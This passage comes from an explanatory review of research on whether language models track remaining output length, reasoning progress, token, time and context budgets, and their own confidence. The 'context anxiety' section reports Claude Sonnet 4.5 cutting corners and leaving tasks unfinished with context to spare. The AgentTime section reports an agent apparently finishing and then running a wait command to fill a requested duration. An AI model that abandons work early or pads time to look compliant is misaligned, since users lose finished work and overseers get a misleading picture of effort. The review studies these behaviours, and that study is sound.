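The constant median, on the other hand, is an easy baseline to beat, because it ignores how much of the answer has already been written. A fairer baseline would count down from the median answer length, using position but no hidden state. The study does not include this baseline, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Guessing the median total length of a GSM8K answer was off by 58.7 tokens on average, and a countdown would have a similar error, so its MAE would probably be around 60, well above the per-token probe's 36.6.

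Two controls with shuffled labels on GSM8K support the same conclusion. A probe trained on labels shuffled across answers had an error of 66.5 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe in the same run. A second probe, trained on labels shuffled only within each answer, had an error of 67.6 tokens. This second probe could still learn which answers were long overall, so the real probe's advantage must come from tracking the position within each answer.

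The result also held in one larger model, Qwen3-32B. On GSM8K, its per-token probe had an error of 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for always predicting the median. The researchers also trained a separate probe on each layer of the smaller Qwen3-4B. The error was high in the early layers and fell mostly in the middle third of the network, so the signal does not come from the current token alone.

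All these figures exclude answers that reached the 1,024-token limit. For Llama, this removed under 1% of GSM8K answers, but 14 to 16% of MATH answers and 31 to 37.5% of OpenThoughts-1k answers. The results therefore omit the longest answers on the datasets where length varies most, and they do not show whether it can be predicted from hidden states that an answer will reach the limit.

### Chance and the wording of the question

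No probe that reads only the prompt's last hidden state can predict whether a particular answer will be short or long, because the software picks tokens at random. To measure this limit, Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new answers from Llama for each GSM8K test question. On average, an answer's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median length of the other nine.

The prompt-end probe missed the total length by 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for a constant guess. It therefore achieved 69% of the improvement that chance leaves possible:

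(58.7 − 42.3) / (58.7 − 34.8) ≈ 0.69.

Half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess was available without access to the model. The researchers also fitted a regression on the prompt's length and the words in it, and its error was 50.5 tokens. These features help predict the solution's length because a long word problem with many quantities usually needs a long solution.

The other half might reflect something the regression is too crude to pick up, such as the number of steps a problem requires. A stronger predictor, such as a second language model reading the same text, might recover that too. The researchers ran this control only for the prompt. They did not test a predictor that reads the answer so far, although a half-written solution contains obvious clues about how much remains. For example, "Therefore, the total is" rarely appears 200 tokens before the end. Such clues could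 account for the per-token probe's entire advantage over the countdown.

### Transfer between datasets

A probe that had only learned the typical answer lengths in its training data should fail on a dataset with different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues trained per-token probes on one dataset and tested them on others. They counted a probe as successful if it did better than always guessing the new dataset's median. This is a strict standard because that median is calculated from the test answers themselves.

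Probes trained on natural-language datasets succeeded in 29 of 44 tests, and probes trained on synthetic datasets in 2 of 28. When tested on the other type of data, natural-language probes succeeded in 10 of 18 tests and synthetic probes in none of 22. For Llama, a probe trained on Count missed by 228.9 tokens on MMLU-Pro, which was worse than a constant guess (172.5). A probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k missed by 100.4 tokens on Count, which was better than a constant guess (117.8).

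The researchers suggest that probes can take a shortcut on synthetic data. The length of a counting answer depends on one number in the prompt, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that number. Countdown allows an even simpler shortcut, since the number just written nearly determines how many tokens remain. A probe that relied on it would predict badly on Count, where the numbers rise toward the end. Llama's Countdown-trained probe had an error of 183.8 tokens on Count.

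Natural-language questions vary more, so a probe trained on them has to rely on something that correlates with length across many kinds of prompt. Even so, 15 of the 44 tests failed, and GSM8K was the hardest target. Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. A probe trained on long answers might correctly track how the remaining length shrinks in short ones but always predict 80 tokens too many, and MAE penalises that as heavily as having the wrong direction altogether.

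### Forecasts before the first token

The countdown works as well as it does because the end of the prompt already contains much of the information needed to predict the response's length. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks with one hidden layer to predict this length from the prompt's hidden states in four instruction-tuned models and their four base models.

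For ordinary chat prompts, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the real lengths in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly, but still positively, in the base models. The probes also worked on prompts they had not been trained on, though less accurately. The same method predicted the number of steps in a maths solution and, better than chance, details such as which animal would appear in a story.

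Testing base models helps show whether the signal is spontaneous, but Merzouk and colleagues tested none. Dong and colleagues conclude that information about length becomes strong only with fine-tuning. However, the gap between base and fine-tuned models may instead exist because base models haven't been trained to end an answer the way an assistant does, which could make the lengths of their answers harder to predict.

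The models in this study always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had only one answer, without the chance variation that limited the GSM8K probe. The researchers did not compare their length probes with a predictor based on the prompt's wording. Given the GSM8K result, some of the correlation probably comes from the wording. They call their finding "planning", but leave open whether the representations influence what the model writes.

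To test whether models can report this forecast, the researchers asked each model to estimate the length of its answer in tokens before giving it, and compared the estimate with the length of the answer it had given without that request. In base models the rank correlation was close to zero, even with worked examples in the prompt. Most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes, which could decode the length of the coming answer. Rank correlation ignores the unit of measurement, so misjudging how long a token is would not by itself explain the failure.

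Training can strengthen such representations. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used reinforcement learning to make models write the number of words a prompt requests. For a target of c words and an answer of L words, the reward was

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c),

so an answer of 80 words to a request for 100 earned 0.8. The researchers also reused each answer as a counting exercise: they showed it to the model with the question of how many words it contained, and trained the model on the correct number.

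They then probed Qwen2.5-7B for the length of its answer at two points. At the first token of the answer, length became decodable at around layer 10. At the last token, where the task is to count what is already there, it was decodable from layer 2. The trained model had the highest scores at both points. Its training targeted length directly, so its representation of length is not spontaneous, but the same layer pattern appeared in the models without this training.

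The score at the first token could also be higher because the trained model kept much more closely to the target length stated in the prompt. This made its answer lengths easier to predict from the prompt, even if it represented the target no better than before training.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models only on the counting exercise, and their ability to write to a requested length hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a benchmark of length instructions, for example, went from 40.9 to 40.7. But when reinforcement learning followed the counting exercise, scores were 3.9 points higher on average across four models than with reinforcement learning alone. Learning to measure a finished text did not by itself teach the models to control the length of a new one, but it made that control easier to learn.

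### Progress through a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long "thinking" phase between special markers before they give their answer. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for a measure of progress through this phase. They labelled the j-th of N thinking tokens with its relative position,

p = j / N,

so the label is 0.5 at the halfway point, whether the phase has 200 tokens or 2,000. This quantity mixes past and future, because computing it requires both the tokens already written and the tokens still to come.

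The experiments used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and two sets of maths problems. A linear probe on the final layer predicted relative position in the thinking phase well, and a small nonlinear network did no better. The probe's weights are called the thinking progress vector. The probe still worked when the prompt's instructions changed, for instance from "think carefully and slowly" to "think quickly", and across thinking phases of different lengths.

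A recurrent network that read the hidden states in order did better still and produced a smooth progress bar. However, a recurrent network can count the tokens it reads, so its advantage is not evidence about the reasoning model. All the predictors in the study read hidden states. A comparison with a predictor that received only the token's position, or only the text, would show how much the hidden states contribute.

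Progress here means the share of tokens generated so far, which can differ from the share of the problem solved. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model as a judge to find the earliest step in a chain of reasoning where the correct answer appeared. The median position of that step was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Much of the remaining text was checking and repetition. A probe reading of 0.4 may therefore come from a point where the model has already reached the correct answer.

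### The jump at "Wait"

The true remaining length falls by exactly one with each token, but a forecast of it can rise if the model writes something that makes a longer answer likely. The clearest example is a retraction, where the model writes "Wait" and begins to question what it has just written.

Merzouk and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, because their main models rarely retract on such easy problems. Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 answers, while Qwen3-4B wrote it 55 times, in 45 of 1,287 answers. At those tokens, the per-token probe's prediction of the remaining output rose by 72.8 tokens on average, and rose in 95% of cases. At comparison tokens from similar positions in answers where the probe had similar errors, the prediction fell by 0.7 tokens on average. Of 7,938 different tokens in the answers, "Wait" had the largest average effect.

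In one answer, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model had just given an age in bold type as its result. The probe predicted that 71 tokens remained, and the prediction rose to 277 at "Wait". The increase was in the right direction but too small, as about 800 tokens actually remained. Large errors were typical of answers with retractions, since 53 of the 55 retractions occurred in the quarter of answers where the probe's errors were largest.

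Eisenstadt and colleagues found a similar pattern with their progress measure. On average, predicted progress fell at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again", and rose at "right", "so" and "okay". In one example, it dropped when the model began solving a counting problem again with a different method.

These results are consistent with a forecast of remaining length, but a much simpler mechanism would also produce them. In the training data, "Wait" comes before long stretches of further text, so the probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects that word. Merzouk and colleagues matched their comparison tokens for position and error but not for identity, and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also tested only one word. A better test would compare retractions with each other to see whether the prediction rises more at a "Wait" that leads to a complete restart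 than at one that leads to a quick check.

### Steering the length of an answer

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Merzouk and colleagues added it to Llama's hidden states while the model answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Their probe reads all layers at once, so they took the vector of its weights for one layer, scaled it to length 1 and added α times the result at every token.

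At layer 24, raising α from −8 to +8 steadily raised the typical ratio of steered to unsteered length from 0.65 to 1.21. The mean answer length rose from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The text stayed fairly normal, judging by the probability the unsteered model assigned to it, but the researchers did not check whether the answers were still correct.

The push worked less well at the other two layers they tried. At layer 8, a push of +4 made answers shorter instead of longer. At layer 16, the same push sent 67% of answers to the 1,024-token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of α after seeing these results. They also didn't compare against random directions, so other pushes of the same size might have similar effects. The opposite effects of positive and negative pushes at layer 24 make this less likely but don't rule it out.

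Eisenstadt and colleagues shortened models' reasoning by steering with their thinking progress vector. In one set-up on GSM8K, the average length fell from about 500 tokens to under 350. With a limit of 512 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 100 of 420 harder problems with steering and 36 without, because steering helped it finish in time more often. Steering helped less at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where the model solved 284 problems with it and 278 without. With a prompt that asked for a concise answer, it solved 316.

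They take this as evidence that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation, but the experiment's design makes that hard to establish. They changed only the final hidden state, which the model converts straight into scores for the next token, so no later layer could use the altered progress value. Adding the same vector every time roughly gives some words a fixed bonus and others a fixed penalty. If the penalty falls on "wait" and "hmm", the reasoning will get shorter whether or not the model uses an estimate of its progress.

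Other studies have controlled length without a probe for remaining length or progress:

- Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, averaged the hidden states over chains of reasoning longer than 1,000 tokens, did the same for chains shorter than 100, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference lengthened the reasoning of three models, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning and made the answers less accurate.
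- *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) built a steering vector from a single problem with one long and one short chain of reasoning. It lengthened or shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on GSM8K.
- Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, altered units that correlate with the number of tokens already written.

The first two vectors may include an expected remaining length, but they also include everything else that distinguishes long reasoning from short, such as hesitation and repeated checking. Sun and colleagues traced much of the tendency towards short reasoning to about 2% of the attention heads, mostly in the middle layers. Weakening the contribution of those heads improved accuracy on problems where the models had reasoned too briefly. The heads might affect how thoroughly the model works, and length might change only as a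 result.

Moon and colleagues asked models to shorten sentences and trained a small neural network to predict how many tokens of the summary the model had already written. Using the output of the second layer's attention step, the network reached an R² of up to 0.99. This is little evidence that the model anticipates its ending, because the network predicted how many tokens had been written rather than how many remained.

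Their intervention on Llama-2-13B is more informative. They multiplied the units that best predicted the count by various factors. When the prompt gave detailed length information, positive factors produced shorter summaries and negative factors produced longer ones. One seven-word summary shrank to six words at a factor of 10 and grew to 19 at −10. Multiplying the least predictive units, which serves as a control, changed almost nothing. These results make sense if higher activity in the predictive units represents more tokens written, because inflating the count would make the model finish sooner.

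In models with grouped-query attention, a newer design in which several heads share some of their computations, scaling the units did not effectively control length until the researchers fine-tuned the model on the task. Where scaling them works, it shows that a model can regulate length by tracking what it has written and comparing that with a target, without storing the number of tokens left.

### A model that predicts its length openly

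The models discussed so far write from left to right, without outputting an estimate of where the text will end. A text diffusion model instead starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises all positions together over a series of steps. The canvas has a fixed size, so the model fills any unused space after the answer with padding tokens.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used this to obtain a length estimate from Google DeepMind's diffusion model. At each step t, the model gives every position i a probability pₜ(i) of being padding. Since padding comes only after the answer, this is also the probability that the answer has ended by that position. Adding up the probabilities that each position still contains text gives the expected length:

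Eₜ[L] = Σᵢ (1 − pₜ(i)).

Suppose a canvas has six positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The expected length is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.25 tokens.

The researchers asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, it gave nearly 100% probability to padding at every position beyond 55, although it was still uncertain about many of the words. The finished answer was 50 tokens long. When they varied the number of sentences requested, the expected length after one step was close to the final length, and two steps later it was almost exact.

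The estimate is part of the model's output, so no probe is needed to read it. The model also uses the estimate, since each step's predictions feed into the next. But a diffusion model has to predict padding to generate text, whereas a left-to-right model only has to decide whether to stop now. The prompts also specified the number of sentences. The example shows that a network can determine the length of an answer before its wording, but not that left-to-right models do so.

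### A plan or a by-product

The forecasts in ordinary models have two possible explanations. The model may estimate how much it will write, store that estimate and use it to determine whether to finish. Alternatively, it may represent the task and the stage it has reached, because both help to predict the next word, and the probe converts these into a number of tokens. For example, a maths solution with two of its four steps complete has perhaps 100 tokens left, but a network can represent "step two of four" without using an estimate of 100 tokens.

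Most of the evidence fits both accounts. If the model represented only the task and the stage, a probe could still beat the constant median and the countdown. Its prediction would still jump at "Wait", because a retraction returns the solution to an earlier stage. Steering could also work, since pushing the hidden state towards "early in a long solution" should lengthen the answer.

The by-product account needs fewer assumptions. Anticipating an ending a few tokens away clearly helps with next-token prediction, but calculating that 200 tokens remain helps much less. Half of the prompt-end improvement on GSM8K came from surface features of the question. The patchy transfer between datasets is also easier to explain if the probe combines several features of the task than if it reads a single general-purpose estimate of remaining length.

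The plan account is best supported when something outside the model sets the length. Dunefsky and colleagues' patching experiment showed that models have mechanisms for comparing progress with a target. None of these studies has shown that a model sets such a target itself when the prompt doesn't supply one.

Two experiments could help decide the matter. The first would give a finished answer to a different model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. If the probe predicted the remaining length equally well, the forecast would reflect the text and not a plan in the model that wrote it. The second is the patching or ablation test that Merzouk and colleagues say is missing. A researcher could take the length component from a point where 300 tokens remain and patch it into a run where 50 remain. If the model uses the forecast, the answer should run longer than usual. If the forecast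 is a by-product, the answer should end at about the usual place.

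## Testing whether models know their token, time and context budgets

A budget is an external limit, such as 2,500 tokens, ten minutes, or the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once). It differs from remaining length, which depends on where the model would stop on its own. For example, if a model has written 900 tokens of an answer that would naturally run to 3,000, its remaining length is 2,100 tokens, but a 2,500-token limit leaves it only 1,600.

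A model can track a budget only if the text states the limit or contains enough evidence to infer it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, infers the line width from earlier newlines. But software often enforces a length limit that appears nowhere in the prompt, in which case the hidden states contain no information about that limit beyond what was typical in training.

Most of the evidence on budgets is behavioural. Researchers ask models for forecasts or observe how they use their budgets. None of the studies below trained a probe on hidden states to look for a remaining token, time or context budget, so we lack evidence on whether models represent such budgets internally. The closest results concern the much smaller counts that models keep when breaking lines or writing sentences of a requested length.

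A successful probe for the remaining budget would also be hard to interpret. If a linear probe can read both the limit and the amount spent from the same hidden state, it can also read their difference, even if the model never computes it.

### Forecasting the cost of a task

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can forecast how much more of a budget they will need to finish a task. They distinguish an internal budget, which is mainly the tokens the agent generates, from external budgets, such as the money, time or warehouse space its actions use.

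The researchers use a two-stage procedure called rollout-replay. First, the agent does the task without a limit while they log the resources each turn uses. Then, for every turn except the last, they show the same agent the run up to that point, with a summary of what it has used, and ask how much more it will need. The agent gives a range or declares the task impossible. Because they ask afterwards, the resources used for forecasting don't count towards the task.

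The agents therefore predict the remaining length of an unconstrained run. The budget matters only for judging whether the run would have succeeded under a cap, such as 2,500 tokens for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

For runs that succeed, a forecast from L to H against a true remaining cost R scores

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has spent 900 tokens on a Sokoban puzzle and then solves it with another 1,000:

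| Forecast of tokens to finish | Contains 1,000? | Width ÷ 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 600 to 1,200 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 400 to 1,600 | Yes | 1.2 | 0 |
| 500 to 800 | No | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | – | 0 |

The range from 400 to 1,600 contains the amount the agent actually used but is too wide to earn any credit. The range from 500 to 800 is optimistic, because the agent expected to use less than it did.

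Lin and colleagues tested five models on Sokoban, questions that need several web searches, software repair, and managing a simulated warehouse. In successful runs, the models' forecast ranges usually missed the actual resource use. On the first three tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, with 46.4% of its ranges on Sokoban containing the actual value. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the warehouse task, with 50.2%. In all 20 combinations of model and task, more forecasts were too low than too high, and weaker models were more optimistic.

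The agents were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The models' forecasts changed during a run but did not reliably improve. The researchers scored judgements of whether a task was still feasible using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to feasible and impossible cases. Gemini's score on Sokoban rose from 40.0% for first-turn judgements to 61.9% across all turns, while Qwen3-235B's score on software repair fell from 47.6% to 35.1%. Some of this difference may come from a change in the mix of cases, since long runs contribute many more turns than short ones.

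In the warehouse task, the researchers also compared the agents' forecasts with simple extrapolation. For example, an agent that has spent $300 in 3 of 12 turns would spend another $900 at the same rate. The agents usually forecast warehouse space better than extrapolation did, but extrapolation was often about as good for money. The agents' forecasts can therefore contain more than arithmetic on the spending summary, though not for every resource.

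Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and needed only the right format. A high score could also reflect an uneven mix of cases. Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of its Sokoban puzzles, so on its runs an agent that always answered "impossible" would be right at least 93% of the time. Predicting a range for resource use was harder to learn. With reinforcement learning added, the share of ranges containing the true amount rose from 10.5% to 47%. When moved to a different task, trained models kept only 17 to 36% of their score.

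### Estimating running time

A model can in principle count the tokens in its context, but the text does not show how fast the hardware produced them. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 through a remote service and 20 on a consumer graphics card.

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Both models' estimates correlated with the true times (0.55 and 0.35), so these models had some information about which tasks take longer. The estimates of the other two models, which were small and open, showed no significant correlation.

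When the models had to pick the slower of two randomly chosen tasks, they were almost always right, but they could have done this using rules of thumb such as "code takes longer than a summary". On 26 pairs chosen to defeat such rules, they scored between 46% and 58%. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled harder was faster, and GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right. This suggests that GPT-5 judged by apparent difficulty, although 11 pairs are few and the other three models scored close to chance on them. The two times in a pair could also be very close, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

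Time estimates were not much more accurate when the model had just finished the task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8, and in longer agent tasks it reported 30 seconds for runs that had taken ten minutes.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks in *AgentTime*. The agents forecast how long each task would take, and the researchers measured the actual times in separate runs without a time limit. In another experiment, the researchers asked the agents to work for a set duration. In the table, a typical error of 2× could mean a forecast of either 5 or 20 minutes for a 10-minute run.

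| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical forecast error | Runs within 5% of requested duration | Typical deviation from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6× | 4% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8× | 39% | 1.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9× | 63% | 1.2× |

The forecasts were often far off, but they rose roughly in proportion to the true running times. The tasks also varied much more in length than Garikaparthi's, which took at most 90 seconds, so long tasks were easier to tell from short ones.

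These agents mostly overestimated how long they would take, whereas those in BAGEN underestimated how many tokens they would need. General optimism about their own work cannot explain both results. The overestimates of time may come from training text, which mostly describes how long tasks take people. In a preliminary test, an earlier Fable model estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, so it adjusted somewhat, but perhaps too little.

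### Why timestamps do not fix the errors

Timestamps do little to help a model forecast how long a task will take, because they don't show the model's speed or how many tokens the task will need. They are more useful afterwards, when the model can subtract the start time from the end time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. When Sol had the full record, including timestamps and the durations of tool calls, its estimates were off by a factor of only 1.07.

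When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. This also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, whose length is a clue to the time spent, so the loss of timestamps may not explain the whole increase. Still, the accurate estimates depended on the written record, so they are not evidence of an internal clock.

An agent also has to check the clock and act on what it reads. All three agents could check the time while they worked, but they differed greatly in how well they kept to a requested duration. When the requested duration for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked 12.1 times longer, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Sol and Astra ran in the same software, so access to a clock does not explain the gap between them. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds but reasoned for ten minutes before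 it first checked the time, and answered after 15 minutes.

Astra's good timing does not show that it knew how much useful work would fit into the time. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to wait. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite an earlier benchmark, TicToc, in which agents had to decide whether information was old enough to need refreshing. The agents kept making mistakes even when given timestamps.

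### Displayed budgets and training to keep to them

Software can keep count for a model that cannot easily do so itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain after each tool response. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions.

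Without the tracker, the agents left much of a large budget unused. On one set of hard search questions, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's budget from 30 to 100 calls increased its average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. With the tracker and a budget of just 10 calls, it answered 12.8% of the questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question, compared with 12.6% at 9.9 cents without the tracker and with a budget of 100. The tracker also includes advice on how to search at different budget levels and a reminder to use the resources well, so the improvement may not come from the budget numbers alone.

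Displaying a budget does not ensure that an agent keeps to it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budgets at every turn. After each turn, the software updated the remaining budget by

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ,

where cₜ is the cost of the turn, and wrote the result into the next message. On a set of app-based coding tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model still exceeded its token budget in more than half of its runs before any further training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success on the task improved its results, but it then spent similar amounts whatever budget it saw.

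Rewards that took the budget into account worked better. The simplest, called Gate, gave 1 for solving the task within the budget and 0 otherwise. Gate and the other stronger rewards taught the model to use more tokens and turns when its budget was larger. With 10 turns available, it made about 1.9 tool calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32. The improvement extended to budgets not used in training and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

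Another reward, Gate-Neg, gave −1 for any overspending. It generally produced the best compliance, but agents trained with it solved fewer tasks within budget. On average, they were 6.0 percentage points behind the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate. An agent that stays within its limit may therefore be giving up early, so compliance alone is a poor measure of how well it plans.

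The same tasks came with different stated budgets, so the changes in usage are good evidence that the trained agents take the number into account. They are not evidence that the agents track their usage spontaneously, because the software calculates the remaining budget and shows it to the agent, which has learned from the reward how to respond. To test whether an agent keeps its own count, researchers could state the limit once, give no updates, and see whether its usage still adapts as it approaches the limit.

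Developers now offer running counts in their products. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, can receive while they work. The server counts the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and text toward the budget. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it.

### Cutting work short as the context fills

The best-known reports of a model reacting to a budget are about the context window. Anthropic found that some models in its coding agents start to wrap up their work too early as they approach what they take to be the context limit, a behaviour it calls "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was so strong that summarising the earlier conversation to free up space did not solve it. The engineers had to start a fresh session with notes on the work so far.

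Fortune (2025) reports similar observations from the AI company Cognition. Near its context limit, Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of space left. Anthropic's prompting advice included a sample instruction telling the model that its context will be compacted automatically and that it should not stop early.

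In these reports, Sonnet 4.5 may have been reacting to a token count in its input rather than to its own sense of how full the context was. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the company's servers tell this model its total context window at the start of every request and the number of tokens remaining after each tool call. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only other model that receives these messages. If Sonnet 4.5 was reacting to the count it was given, stopping with ample space left would be a poor response to that count, not a sign that the model had lost track of it.

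Claude Opus 4.5 does not receive the messages, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it did not stop early in the same set-up. This is consistent with the displayed count causing the early stopping, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also differ in size and training. A direct test would run Sonnet 4.5 on the same long tasks with the true count, a false count and no count. If the model stopped early only when the displayed number was low, the number would be the cause. If it also stopped early with no count, it would have to be estimating the remaining space from the text itself or reacting to something else about long conversations.

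## Testing for confidence and coming correctness

Whether an answer will be correct depends on the world as well as the text, so the hidden states can hold at most an estimate of its correctness. Researchers often call this estimate confidence, but they also use the word for two other quantities.

### Three quantities called confidence

- Token confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens it writes.
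- Internal confidence is information in the hidden states about whether the answer is, or will be, right.
- Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a model's stated confidence differs from a probe's estimate. The question was which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen3-14B answered York, with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100, but the right answer is Glasgow. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer estimated a chance of about 66% that the answer would be right.

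This line of research largely goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which found that models can estimate the probability that their own answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from a question whether they know the answer.

Token confidence measures how predictable the wording is. A model that might begin its answer with either "Canberra" or "The capital" divides its probability between them, although both lead to the right answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of neuron that regulate token confidence. Entropy neurons change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Token frequency neurons shift each token's probability towards or away from its overall frequency in text, and less confident predictions tend to be closer to those frequencies.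 Confidence in the next token may be high even if the answer is wrong.

Most of the information a probe finds about a model's internal confidence can also be present in the model's output probabilities. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment with the model that always answered YES, the gap between its output scores for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.96. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage was only 0.008. The first model always answered YES because its score for YES was too high on every question, and lowering that score by one fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

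### Calibration error

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of success: of the answers with a confidence of 70%, 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers n in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy − confidence|.

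Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.16, and the model is overconfident in both bins. Since 62 of the 100 answers are right, a model that stated 62% every time would have an ECE of 0. But its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC would be 0.5, compared with 0.60 for the model in the table. A useful confidence score needs both a low calibration error and a high AUROC.

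### Stated confidence and a calibrated probe

Xi and colleagues compared stated confidence with a linear probe in two reasoning models. They put the probe at the boundary between the chain of reasoning and the answer, and trained it only on questions from TriviaQA. Each model then answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets ten times. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
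|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's stated confidence stayed high on datasets where it was usually wrong. On EntityQuestions, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529. Giving every answer a confidence of 73%, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, would have produced a lower ECE of about 0.46. Rescaling the stated confidence to fit TriviaQA still left an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three datasets. The probe's scores did fall with accuracy, although its training data included no examples from the harder datasets.

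A probe is no help to a user who sees only text, so the researchers trained models to state the probe's score themselves:

1. The reasoning model answers each training question 20 times, writing out its reasoning and a confidence.
2. The probe scores every answer.
3. The researchers replace the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever it appears in the reasoning. In the York example, 85 becomes 66, and the wrong answer stays.
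4. Another language model rates whether the wording still fits the number. This filters out texts that call something "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
5. The researchers fine-tune the base model from the same family on 10,000 of the resulting texts.

The new model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.113 on average over the other datasets, down from 0.178 and 0.542. Fine-tuning on the same texts without replacing the numbers left the ECE at 0.159 and 0.522, so most of the improvement came from the new numbers. The researchers also tried using the share of the 20 answers that were right as the label. This share estimated the model's success rate more accurately, but training on it gave an ECE of 0.227 on the other datasets, compared with 0.113 for the probe's scores. They suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information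 that the model already represents.

After this training, the model states a calibrated estimate, but that doesn't establish that it reads the estimate from its internal state. It may instead have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The best results came from giving all answers to a question the same label, the probe's average score, which fits that explanation.

The probe also doesn't reliably detect misconceptions that the model holds consistently. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

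### Correctness during reasoning and early stopping

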